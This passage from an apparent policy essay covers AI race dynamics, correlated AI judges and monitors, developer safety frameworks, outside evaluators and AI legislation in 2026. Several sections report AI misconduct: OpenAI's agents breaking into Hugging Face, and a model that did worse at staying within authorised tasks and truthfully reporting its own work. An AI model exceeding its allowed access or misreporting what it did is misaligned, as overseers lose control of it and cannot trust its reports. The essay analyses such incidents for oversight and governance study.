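When judges' errors are independent, *ρ* is zero and the variance keeps shrinking as judges are added. If errors are positively correlated, *K* judges are worth only *K*/[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones, and never more than 1/*ρ*, however many are added. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two. By this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, at which even a hundred judges would be worth fewer than three. Because some items are hard for everybody, the study compared the panel's accuracy with that of hypothetical judges whose errors were independent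 apart from the shared difficulty of the items. Any shortfall from that benchmark comes from something else the judges share.

Voting does sometimes help. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one AI model with three different methods to identify who was speaking in recordings of city council meetings. The methods were right between 84.7 and 86.7 per cent of the time, and their majority 87.7 per cent. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have reached about 94 per cent, so voting achieved roughly an eighth of the possible gain over the best single method. About a quarter of each method's errors were unique to it, because each method gave the model different examples or different stretches of the recording.

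Another approach is to weight the models instead of counting them equally. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) estimates each model's reliability from the pattern of answers, without an answer key. Asking each model the same question several times raised the method's score from about 72 to about 77. Repetition can show a model's uncertainty, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the models make every time. When models share an error, their agreement can also make them look more reliable than they are.

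### When rival institutions consult similar models

Suppose that a developer's safety team, an outside evaluator and a government agency each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw in a new model. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8 per cent. If they all rely on the same AI model to find flaws, they all miss whatever it misses, and the chance rises to 20 per cent. If they all rely on it in the same half of cases and work independently in the rest, the chance is still 10.4 per cent. Adding a fourth institution that does the same lowers this only to about 10.1 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why the number of institutions is a poor measure of how many independent checks there are.

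Using one model to check another can also bias the results when the two are similar. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. This overrating was worst for models from the same company. It underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever it disagreed. An evaluator who used an older model to test a new one could therefore underestimate the new one's abilities, which is more harmful than overestimating them when the test is for dangerous abilities.

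Kim and colleagues also simulated how similar judgements affect people outside the institutions. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the firms had chosen independently at random. Some of this is accurate agreement, since twenty perfectly accurate firms would all interview the same quarter and turn away the rest. But an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way can't rely on a second firm to correct the first. Lindblom expected that kind of correction from having many decision-makers.

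This can happen even when every institution acts sensibly, because each has good reason to consult the most accurate model it can get, and the most accurate models make the most similar errors. This is parametric adjustment, because each institution ignores how its choice reduces the variety of models in use. Kim and colleagues cite a model by Manish Raghavan in which competitors can gain by choosing a less accurate AI model that differs from their rivals'. Institutions that check one another get no such reward. An agency that picked a weaker but more independent model would be responsible for more errors, while the benefit would go to the system as a whole.

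Institutions can keep some independence by giving a model different evidence, as the study of council meetings did, or by running tests whose results don't depend on any language model's judgement. Their different aims also help, because a group that opposes a release will ask a model for reasons against it and may find flaws that the developer never asked about. However, a model that cannot recognise a particular flaw will miss it no matter who is asking.

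## Parametric adjustment: how AI developers respond to each other's pace

Suppose a developer has planned three months of safety tests for a new model when a rival launches a similar one. Customers start to leave, so the developer cuts the tests to two months. This is parametric adjustment, because the developer treats the rival's launch as a fact to work around and does not consider how the rival will respond. If the rival then shortens its own tests, both companies end up testing less than they wanted to, and neither is further ahead. In most markets, a rush to launch mainly affects the companies and their customers, but with frontier AI it can also endanger other people.

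### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, present a simple mathematical model of this danger. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill, *c*, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is small, teams differ little in skill, so reducing safety is the main way to get ahead.

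Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In a race between five teams with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, where nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, all five start with complete safety. Each has a 20 per cent chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.20. If one team alone cut its safety to 0.7, its chance of winning would rise to about 35 per cent and its expected payoff to 0.7 × 0.35, or about 0.245. But all five have the same incentive, and when they all cut their safety to 0.7, each still has a 20 per cent chance of winning and its expected payoff falls to 0.7 × 0.20, or 0.14.

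If each team now takes the others' safety level of 0.7 as given, its best reply is 0.55. The best reply to 0.55 is about 0.48, and further replies bring the level down towards 0.4. At 0.4, cutting safety by another 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by 0.005. Because winning is worth 0.4 more to it than losing, it would gain 0.002. It would also lose 0.002, because the cut would make a win 0.01 riskier and its chance of winning is 0.20. The teams therefore stop there, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Each has an expected payoff of 0.08 and is no more likely to win than when everyone was safe.

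In general, when teams know nothing about skill, they settle at a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that formula gives 1 or more.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams anticipate one another and go straight to this Nash equilibrium. Parametric adjusters only react, but in this example they reach the same equilibrium, and the paper mentions such step-by-step cuts as one way teams could get there in practice. Foresight alone does not prevent this outcome, because knowing where the race leads gives no team a reason to stop on its own. Many of the parametric adjusters in Scharpf and Mohr's simulations never settled, whereas these reliably settle on a bad outcome. Reacting takes time, which gives others a chance to step in. It also requires each team to see how careful its rivals are, but real developers can see a rival's launch more easily than its precautions,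 and may think the rival cut more corners than it did.

### More teams, more enmity and more information

The table shows the chance of disaster when *µ* = 2, using the paper's formulas.

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Every team knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
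| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. When nobody knows any team's skill, a team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less to lose by making a win riskier. But more teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. With *µ* = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1 per cent with five. Then only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a larger group is more likely to contain a strong team that can win safely.

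Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. A team that learns it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. If every team's skill is public, the strongest team has to limit its precautions to stay ahead of the runner-up. With enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3 in skill, its safety level can be at most 0.3, because above that the runner-up could overtake it by abandoning precautions.

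When skill matters little and enmity is low, however, making skill public can be much safer than keeping it private. With two teams, *µ* = 0.5 and enmity of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 72 per cent if each team knows only its own skill and 35 per cent if each knows both teams' skill. The finding that making skill public can be worse concerns only knowledge of skill, so it is not an argument against developers telling each other about their precautions.

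The model assumes a single race with a single prize, whereas AI developers release one system after another and the runner-up still has customers. It also leaves out the possibility that customers will punish a company whose products misbehave. Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for the AI industry, so the percentages are only illustrations. The model shows how developers' sensible responses to each other could add up to a dangerous race, but whether they are in one depends on how they actually behave.

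### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model needs strong safeguards before release if it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. But if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

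Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The last condition does prevent the worst kind of spiral. Two developers that both follow such a rule can't keep lowering each other's safety standards, because the more careful one must keep its standards above the other's, and the less careful one then has no justification for relaxing its own. But a third company that ignores safety altogether could lower the minimum standard for both.

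The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks because it covers only the danger OpenAI would add, taking other developers' releases as given. If five developers each add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, each can call its own share small, even though together they have added ten. Each developer that relaxes its safety requirements also raises the baseline against which the next one measures the risk it would add.

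This version of the framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but still linked to this version in *Path to Astra* the following month. Mengesha (2026) writes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic's policy contained a similar provision. Mengesha approves of safety rules that openly state how a developer will respond to others, but objects that this provision only loosens a commitment and does not limit the harm once a rival has released a dangerous model.

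In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if other developers did not. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, cited this in November when it organised a public statement against the company.

Rosenbacke and colleagues give the usual case against pausing alone, which is that a company could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. The worked example above partly supports them. If one of the five teams returned to complete safety and the other four stayed at 0.4, its chance of winning would fall from 20 per cent to about 3, while the chance of disaster would fall only from 60 per cent to 58. But this calculation is parametric, since it assumes that the other four won't respond. If the careful team left the race altogether and the others adjusted to having one rival fewer, the chance of disaster would fall to 50 per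 cent. So in the model a lone pause could make everyone somewhat safer, but only the team that paused would give up its chance of winning.

Anthropic can still pause without having promised to, but its rivals can no longer count on it to do so. That matters if any of them would have slowed down in response.

### OpenAI holds a model back

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 fits the racing model less well. In August it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. It said that securing its systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity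 it monitored. It cited its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might be able to carry out highly dangerous cyberattacks.

In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. A week later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within the tasks users had authorised and one of truthfully reporting what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

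OpenAI compared its new AI model with its own earlier one, and did not use its rivals' standards as an excuse to release it. A team in Armstrong and colleagues' model would not behave like this, because it would raise its safety only if its rivals became less of a threat. OpenAI's decision is therefore evidence against the view that competition always pushes safety down.

This evidence is limited, though. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product, so OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to hold it back. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and Beaumont notes that companies faced new pressure at the time to answer for how people could abuse their models. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. And by September the heads of several rival companies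 had also called for a slower pace, so OpenAI may have expected to lose less by waiting than it would have a year earlier.

### A standard that others copy

Parametric adjustment can also spread good practices. When one developer adopts a precaution, it might become more attractive to others, for example because customers start to expect it or because the first developer works out how to do it cheaply. Other developers may then adopt it without anyone asking them to, even if the first developer didn't intend to influence them.

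Published safety frameworks look like a case of parametric adjustment. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and other developers did so later. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what these policies share in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including conditions for halting development, timetables for testing, and internal and external oversight. METR also notes that each policy takes its own approach.

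Governments were asking developers for these documents, so similarities between them don't prove that developers copied each other. OpenAI (2025) presented its framework as progress on voluntary commitments it made at international summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Since then the law has become another reason to publish. In May 2026 OpenAI issued a separate governance document to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union.

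Details that no government had requested are better evidence that developers respond to each other. A footnote in OpenAI's 2025 framework credits Anthropic's policy with a similar pair of reports, one on what a model can do and one on its safeguards. Another says that OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework for its criteria for deciding which dangers to track. So developers seem to have read and borrowed from one another, though government pressure is probably much of the reason so many published a framework at all.

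It is easier for a developer to copy the format of a report than to obey a rule that delays a profitable product. Mengesha argues that companies gain privately from speed, while everyone shares the benefits of being able to absorb a shock. Companies also resist precise rules about when they will act, because such rules limit their freedom to bargain with regulators and competitors. The easy parts of a framework are therefore likely to spread further than the demanding ones. Clauses that let a developer relax its rules when a rival does are also easy to adopt, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have had one.

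Rosenbacke and colleagues are more hopeful. They studied fifty older safeguards, such as referees in sport and the requirement for a second signature, and found that nearly all of them began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. They propose that developers start by publishing who has the power to stop a release, which need not slow anyone down. But their sample includes only rules that caught on, so it can't show how many others began the same way and disappeared because nobody copied them.

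In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a standard that would be a harder test. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If rivals adopt this standard before any law requires it, and stop runs that fail to meet it, that would be much stronger evidence that a costly standard can spread by example.

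### Telling a race from ordinary competition

Developers are racing in the dangerous sense when they reduce their precautions because a rival is close. Faster releases are not enough to show this, because a company under pressure can also launch sooner by hiring more testers or buying more computing power. Detecting a race would require knowing how long a company tested each model, how many failed tests its managers overruled, and how much computing power it used for monitoring. If testing time and monitoring fell and overruled failures rose after rivals' launches, and these changes reversed when rivals fell behind, the company would probably be racing.

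Developers may speed up at the same time for a shared reason, such as a new generation of chips, without reacting to each other. A company's response to a rival's surprise launch is better evidence of adjustment, especially if the company had already written down its testing plan. Researchers could also compare how carefully a company handled two AI models with similar safety test results, one finished when the company had a comfortable lead and the other when a rival was about to overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues' theoretical model predicts that the company would be less careful with the second.

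OpenAI's clause about rivals could help here, because it requires the company to announce when it uses the clause to relax its safeguards. But the lack of an announcement would be weak evidence that the safeguards were unchanged, since a company can also relax them by rewriting the whole policy.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it is to infer a motive from a lapse. Before August 2026, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover all the training runs in which models used tools. A company in a hurry might leave such a gap, but so might one that had underestimated its models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May and did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. That suggests ignorance, although engineers with more time might have looked into the traffic sooner. Internal records could settle the question if they showed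 that managers had rejected a proposal for fuller monitoring because a rival was close.

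## Deference, bargaining and conditional promises among AI developers and governments

Developers that only react to one another can end up in a race none of them wants, as Armstrong and colleagues' model shows. Lindblom's other methods might help them escape it. A developer could defer, by avoiding steps that would harm others, or bargain, by offering to slow down if its rivals do too. In September 2026 the heads of the leading companies came close to making such offers in public.

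### The September statements

Pressure to slow down had been building inside the companies. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that by 9 September OpenAI was itself calling for a slower race. That week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

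Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, sets out its three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards that limit the rate of unchecked progress.
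3. Democratic governments seek deals with authoritarian ones, beginning where every side would benefit. Amodei's example is a ban on making biological weapons with the help of AI.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever others did. He thought even a couple of years of slower development would give researchers time to reduce the danger.

Altman answered the same day. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right." Hassabis said the direction was right but the details still needed work, and neither reply included a promise. On 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable and called for global standards, according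 to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. He has also said pacing does not mean stopping innovation, as Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

In Lindblom's terms, Amodei combined partisan discussion with a prior decision, because he argued for a slower pace and acted first on the one step he could take alone. The other two steps need others' agreement. The leaders had therefore endorsed a direction without promising a particular speed.

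### What the companies did next

Anthropic moved quickly to give outside evaluators access. On 18 September it named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). On 15 October it began giving a team from METR employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into.

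METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this was confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic arguably kept that promise, because METR stated its main conclusions freely and could say where redactions mattered, but readers cannot check most of the evidence behind those conclusions.

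Two months later, on 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would work with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. METR will study bad behaviour by models in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities within that run.

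Several safety researchers thought this fell well short of what Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

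Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a weaker commitment, the accord that companies signed at the White House. He is right about the gap, since visitors with a fixed term and a list of approved contacts do not have an employee's access. OpenAI could still close it by extending the pilots.

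Six companies signed that accord on 29 September: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes them as a continuation of self-regulation. The commitments had no dates until December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company has now agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance by then. The audits have no completion deadline. Musk's and Hassabis's companies have therefore promised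 some outside scrutiny, though an auditor may see much less than an evaluator who works permanently inside the company.

There is less evidence that development slowed. OpenAI paused some training and shelved a model that autumn. But NPR says METR's report, which covers the month after Amodei's essay, is about Anthropic using AI to speed up model development significantly. This broke no promise, because Amodei had committed Anthropic only to giving evaluators access.

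### A promise that depends on the other side

Imagine two developers, North and South, that each choose to work slowly or fast. In each cell of the table, North's payoff comes first.

| | South goes slowly | South goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **North goes slowly** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **North goes fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If South goes slowly, North gets 4 by going fast and 3 by going slowly. If South goes fast, North gets 2 by going fast and 1 by going slowly. North therefore goes fast whatever South does, and South, which faces the same payoffs, does too. Each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both went slowly. In this prisoner's dilemma, a promise to slow down if the other does is worthless, because each developer would gain by breaking it.

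Now suppose evaluators expose any developer that speeds up while the other is still going slowly, and the exposed developer loses customers and trust worth 1.5. Its payoff falls from 4 to 2.5, so neither developer gains by speeding up first. The other payoffs stay the same, because a developer that speeds up after its rival does is not breaking a conditional promise. It is now stable for both to go slowly. Unfortunately, it is also stable for both to go fast, since a developer that slowed down alone would get 1 instead of 2.

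The outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. If North thinks South will go slowly with probability *q*, it expects a payoff of 3*q* + (1 − *q*) from going slowly and 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from going fast, so going slowly is better only if *q* is above two thirds. Public statements like those of September bind nobody, but they could still matter if they make each company more confident that the others will go slowly. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it helps establish common knowledge that the industry may need ways to coordinate.

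One developer can also go first. If North visibly slows down, South does best by slowing down as well, because its payoff is then 3 rather than 2.5. Without the evaluators, South would speed up and leave North with a payoff of 1.

The expected penalty for a breach has to be more than 1 for any of this to work. If evaluators caught only half of all breaches, the penalty for being caught would have to be more than 2. Evaluators would also have to report breaches quickly, because a rival that learned of one after four months might already be far behind.

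Today's evaluators cannot do this. Most examine safety practices rather than speed, and the companies have not agreed on what would count as slow. METR's study of Anthropic comes closest to measuring speed, but it also shows that the evidence needed to convince a rival that Anthropic was going slowly might teach that rival how to go faster. An evaluator could avoid this problem by reporting only whether a developer had stayed within a set limit, but rivals would first have to agree on the limit and trust the evaluator.

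### Competition law

Amodei's second step requires companies to make agreements with competitors, which competition law restricts. Rivals generally may not agree to limit what they produce, because customers would pay more or get worse products. A pact to delay new AI models could look like that kind of agreement, so Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. He wrote that governments only need to permit these discussions, not join them.

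The EU cannot grant such a waiver. Constantin points out that it abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and that its only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. Companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement does enough good to be lawful. The European Commission can give informal guidance on novel questions, though this does not bind the courts, so Constantin's conclusion that companies have nobody to ask is slightly too strong.

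The law allows a good deal of adjustment. A developer can adopt a precaution alone, and others can copy it. The companies can carry out most of their accord commitments without consulting one another, since each hires its own auditor and sets its own standards. Legal trouble is more likely once one company tells another that it will wait three months if the other does, which is the kind of promise needed given the payoffs in the table.

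One good reason to restrict such talks is that AI companies could use a conversation about safety to hold back a cheaper competitor. In Scharpf and Mohr's simulations, a coalition that could impose its choice sometimes gained at the expense of outsiders in a similar way. Amodei's suggestion that governments need only permit the discussions therefore seems unwise. Customers would have some protection if an official sat in on the talks, or if the companies had to publish what they agreed.

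### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

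The words "where appropriate" let each signer decide when testing is needed, so it would be hard to show that anyone broke the promise. The Paris Call therefore does little to make a conditional promise credible. The alerts could be more useful, because a developer that hears of a rival's incident can check its own systems for the same fault.

OpenAI cannot gain confidence about Google's pace from a document that Google has not signed. Google and Meta did sign the White House accord, but Microsoft did not, so the two documents have different signers, although OpenAI and Anthropic signed both.

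### The United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have no agreement that limits how fast anyone may develop frontier AI. The closest they have come is a narrow statement in November 2024, in which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement provided for no inspections, and it was easy to make because neither side had much to gain from handing that decision to a machine.

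The United States could relax its restrictions on advanced chips in return for limits on how Chinese developers use them, and China could offer inspections. But the chips would also help China catch up, and Amodei thinks fear of that limits any slowdown.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point to an encouraging precedent in the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Each country even stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories, an arrangement similar to having evaluators work inside an AI company. However, software is harder to inspect than missiles. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but outside observers cannot easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools that could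 close gaps like this one.

### Votes on data centres

Some voters hold a veto over part of the AI industry. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states, which would restrict construction in various ways. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

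These votes work much like the vetoes in Scharpf and Mohr's simulations. Residents can block a project that would leave them worse off, and a company that still wants to build can offer compensation, for instance by paying for its own power supply. But the veto protects only against harms near the building. A company that loses in one town can try another, and the models it trains there will affect people everywhere.

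Rosenbacke and colleagues note that at most AI companies, no outsider holds a comparable veto over training or releasing a model. The European Commission is a partial exception because it can order a model off the European market, but such an order can't undo harm the model has already done or stop the company from using it elsewhere. A resident worried about noise from a data center's cooling fans can therefore have more influence than one worried about a cyberattack by the model.

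### Conditions for a successful small coalition

In Scharpf and Mohr's simulations, two or three players who planned together achieved good results for the whole group, as long as outsiders could veto losses and accept compensation. Frontier AI meets only some of the conditions for that result.

**Dispersed resources.** Power is dispersed among the developers because none can dictate to the rest. They are few enough to talk to one another directly, since the six that signed the White House accord form only fifteen pairs. In the simulations, however, every player could act and every player's payoff counted. At the frontier, a handful of companies make the important decisions, and most of the people who could be harmed have hardly any influence over them.

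Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely founders of a leading coalition, since they made similar commitments within a day of each other and signed the same two documents. So far they have acted in parallel without planning together, each choosing its own evaluators and setting its own terms of access. METR works inside both companies and could eventually tell each whether the other is keeping its word. Their coalition would still face the problem that Scharpf and Mohr saw in coalitions of friends, because the companies and governments most likely to undermine a slowdown, including China's, would be outside it.

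A consent rule is the condition furthest from being met. A developer can expose everyone to a new risk without asking, and careful developers have no means of stopping a reckless one. Introducing a consent rule now could even make a slowdown harder, because investors who have paid for computing power in the expectation of rapid growth could object that a slower pace would leave them worse off, and demand compensation. A company can compensate a town for its water, but it could not compensate for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so for the gravest risks there would have to be a veto that payment could not override.

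**Little concern for relative gains.** If North cares only about its lead over South, mutual slowness in the payoff table is worth 0 to it, while speeding up against a slow South is worth 1.5 (2.5 − 1), even with the evaluators in place. To deter North, exposure would have to reduce its payoff by twice as much, from 2.5 to 1. If North cares about its own payoff and also counts each point of lead as worth *w* points, it keeps its promise only when *w* is below one third.

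It is hard to tell how much the companies care about their lead. A company protecting its advantage would be expected to make redactions like Anthropic's, but a company that sincerely wanted the whole field to slow down would also keep such information from its rivals. Governments are more plainly concerned, and with reason, because a country that falls behind may fear that its rival will use the lead against it. Agreement should be easiest where going faster would give neither side an advantage. Amodei's proposed starting point, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, fits this condition well, since a contagious disease could spread back to the country that released it. But such a ban would leave both countries free to race towards more capable general-purpose models.

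## Partisan analysis in debates over AI law

Companies, investors and campaigners try to persuade legislators to write AI law their way, so much of the research that legislators see comes from people with a stake in the result. Lindblom used the term "partisan analysis" for research and argument that people produce to win others over to a position they already hold. He described it in his 1968 book *The Policy-Making Process* and returned to it in "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through" in 1979. He thought that people mostly use analysis as a tool in politics, though many of his colleagues saw it as an alternative to politics. He also thought that analysis used this way can make policy more intelligent.

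### How an interested argument can inform

Suppose a cycling group wants a bicycle lane on a shopping street. The shopkeepers don't care about cyclists' convenience, so the group reports that sales rose on a similar street after a lane opened. A drivers' group that wants to keep the parking spaces now has a reason to check the figures, and finds that the cyclists compared October with December. The shopkeepers now know more about the lane and the evidence for it, although neither group has changed its mind.

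The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts gave a mathematical version of this argument in 1986. In their model, advocates know all the facts and can withhold them but can't forge them. If for every wrong decision at least one advocate would prefer the right one, that advocate will produce the missing fact, and even a decision-maker who believes whatever it is shown will decide as well as if it knew everything.

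In *The politics and economics of public spending* (1968), Charles Schultze, who had recently run the US Bureau of the Budget, accepted that budgets come out of bargaining, but wanted government analysts to join in as "partisan efficiency advocates". Farmers lobby for farm programmes and builders for dams, but hardly anyone lobbies for getting the same result at lower cost. Schultze's analysts would fill a gap in Lindblom's scheme, because rivals have no reason to expose waste that benefits them all.

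Partisan analysis works well only when rivals have comparable resources and access to the evidence, and when their audience can judge who is right. Without comparable resources, bad arguments will go unanswered. By 1979 Lindblom had come to think that business had far greater resources than anyone else.

Sceptics object that people use analysis to justify positions they hold for other reasons. This is often true of advocates, but their analysis can still matter to an undecided audience, such as the shopkeepers the cyclists were trying to persuade. It can also be useful to opponents, because a specific claim gives them something to check. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei was asking for an industry-wide slowdown while his own company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. This is a good reason to examine Amodei's proposals closely, but it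 doesn't show that they are wrong. The sceptics' objection is much stronger when the audience has also made up its mind, or will decide based on who can hurt it at the next election.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing of AI models for grave risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. In October, safety advocates accused Anthropic of proposing rules that were too weak.

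Anthropic turned its proposals into a draft bill and showed it in confidence to a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the draft and published it on 16 October. Under the draft, the US Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Developers could pay the evaluators who checked their models, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

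Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) thought Anthropic's draft was better on companies' security and on the risks of automating AI research, but much weaker overall. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics within days. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his answer at length and disputes it. The table compares the main objections with what Cimino offered.

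| The draft | Objection | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Overrides state laws on frontier AI and bars states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk** | May make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now | Will revise the wording to give states a clearer role |
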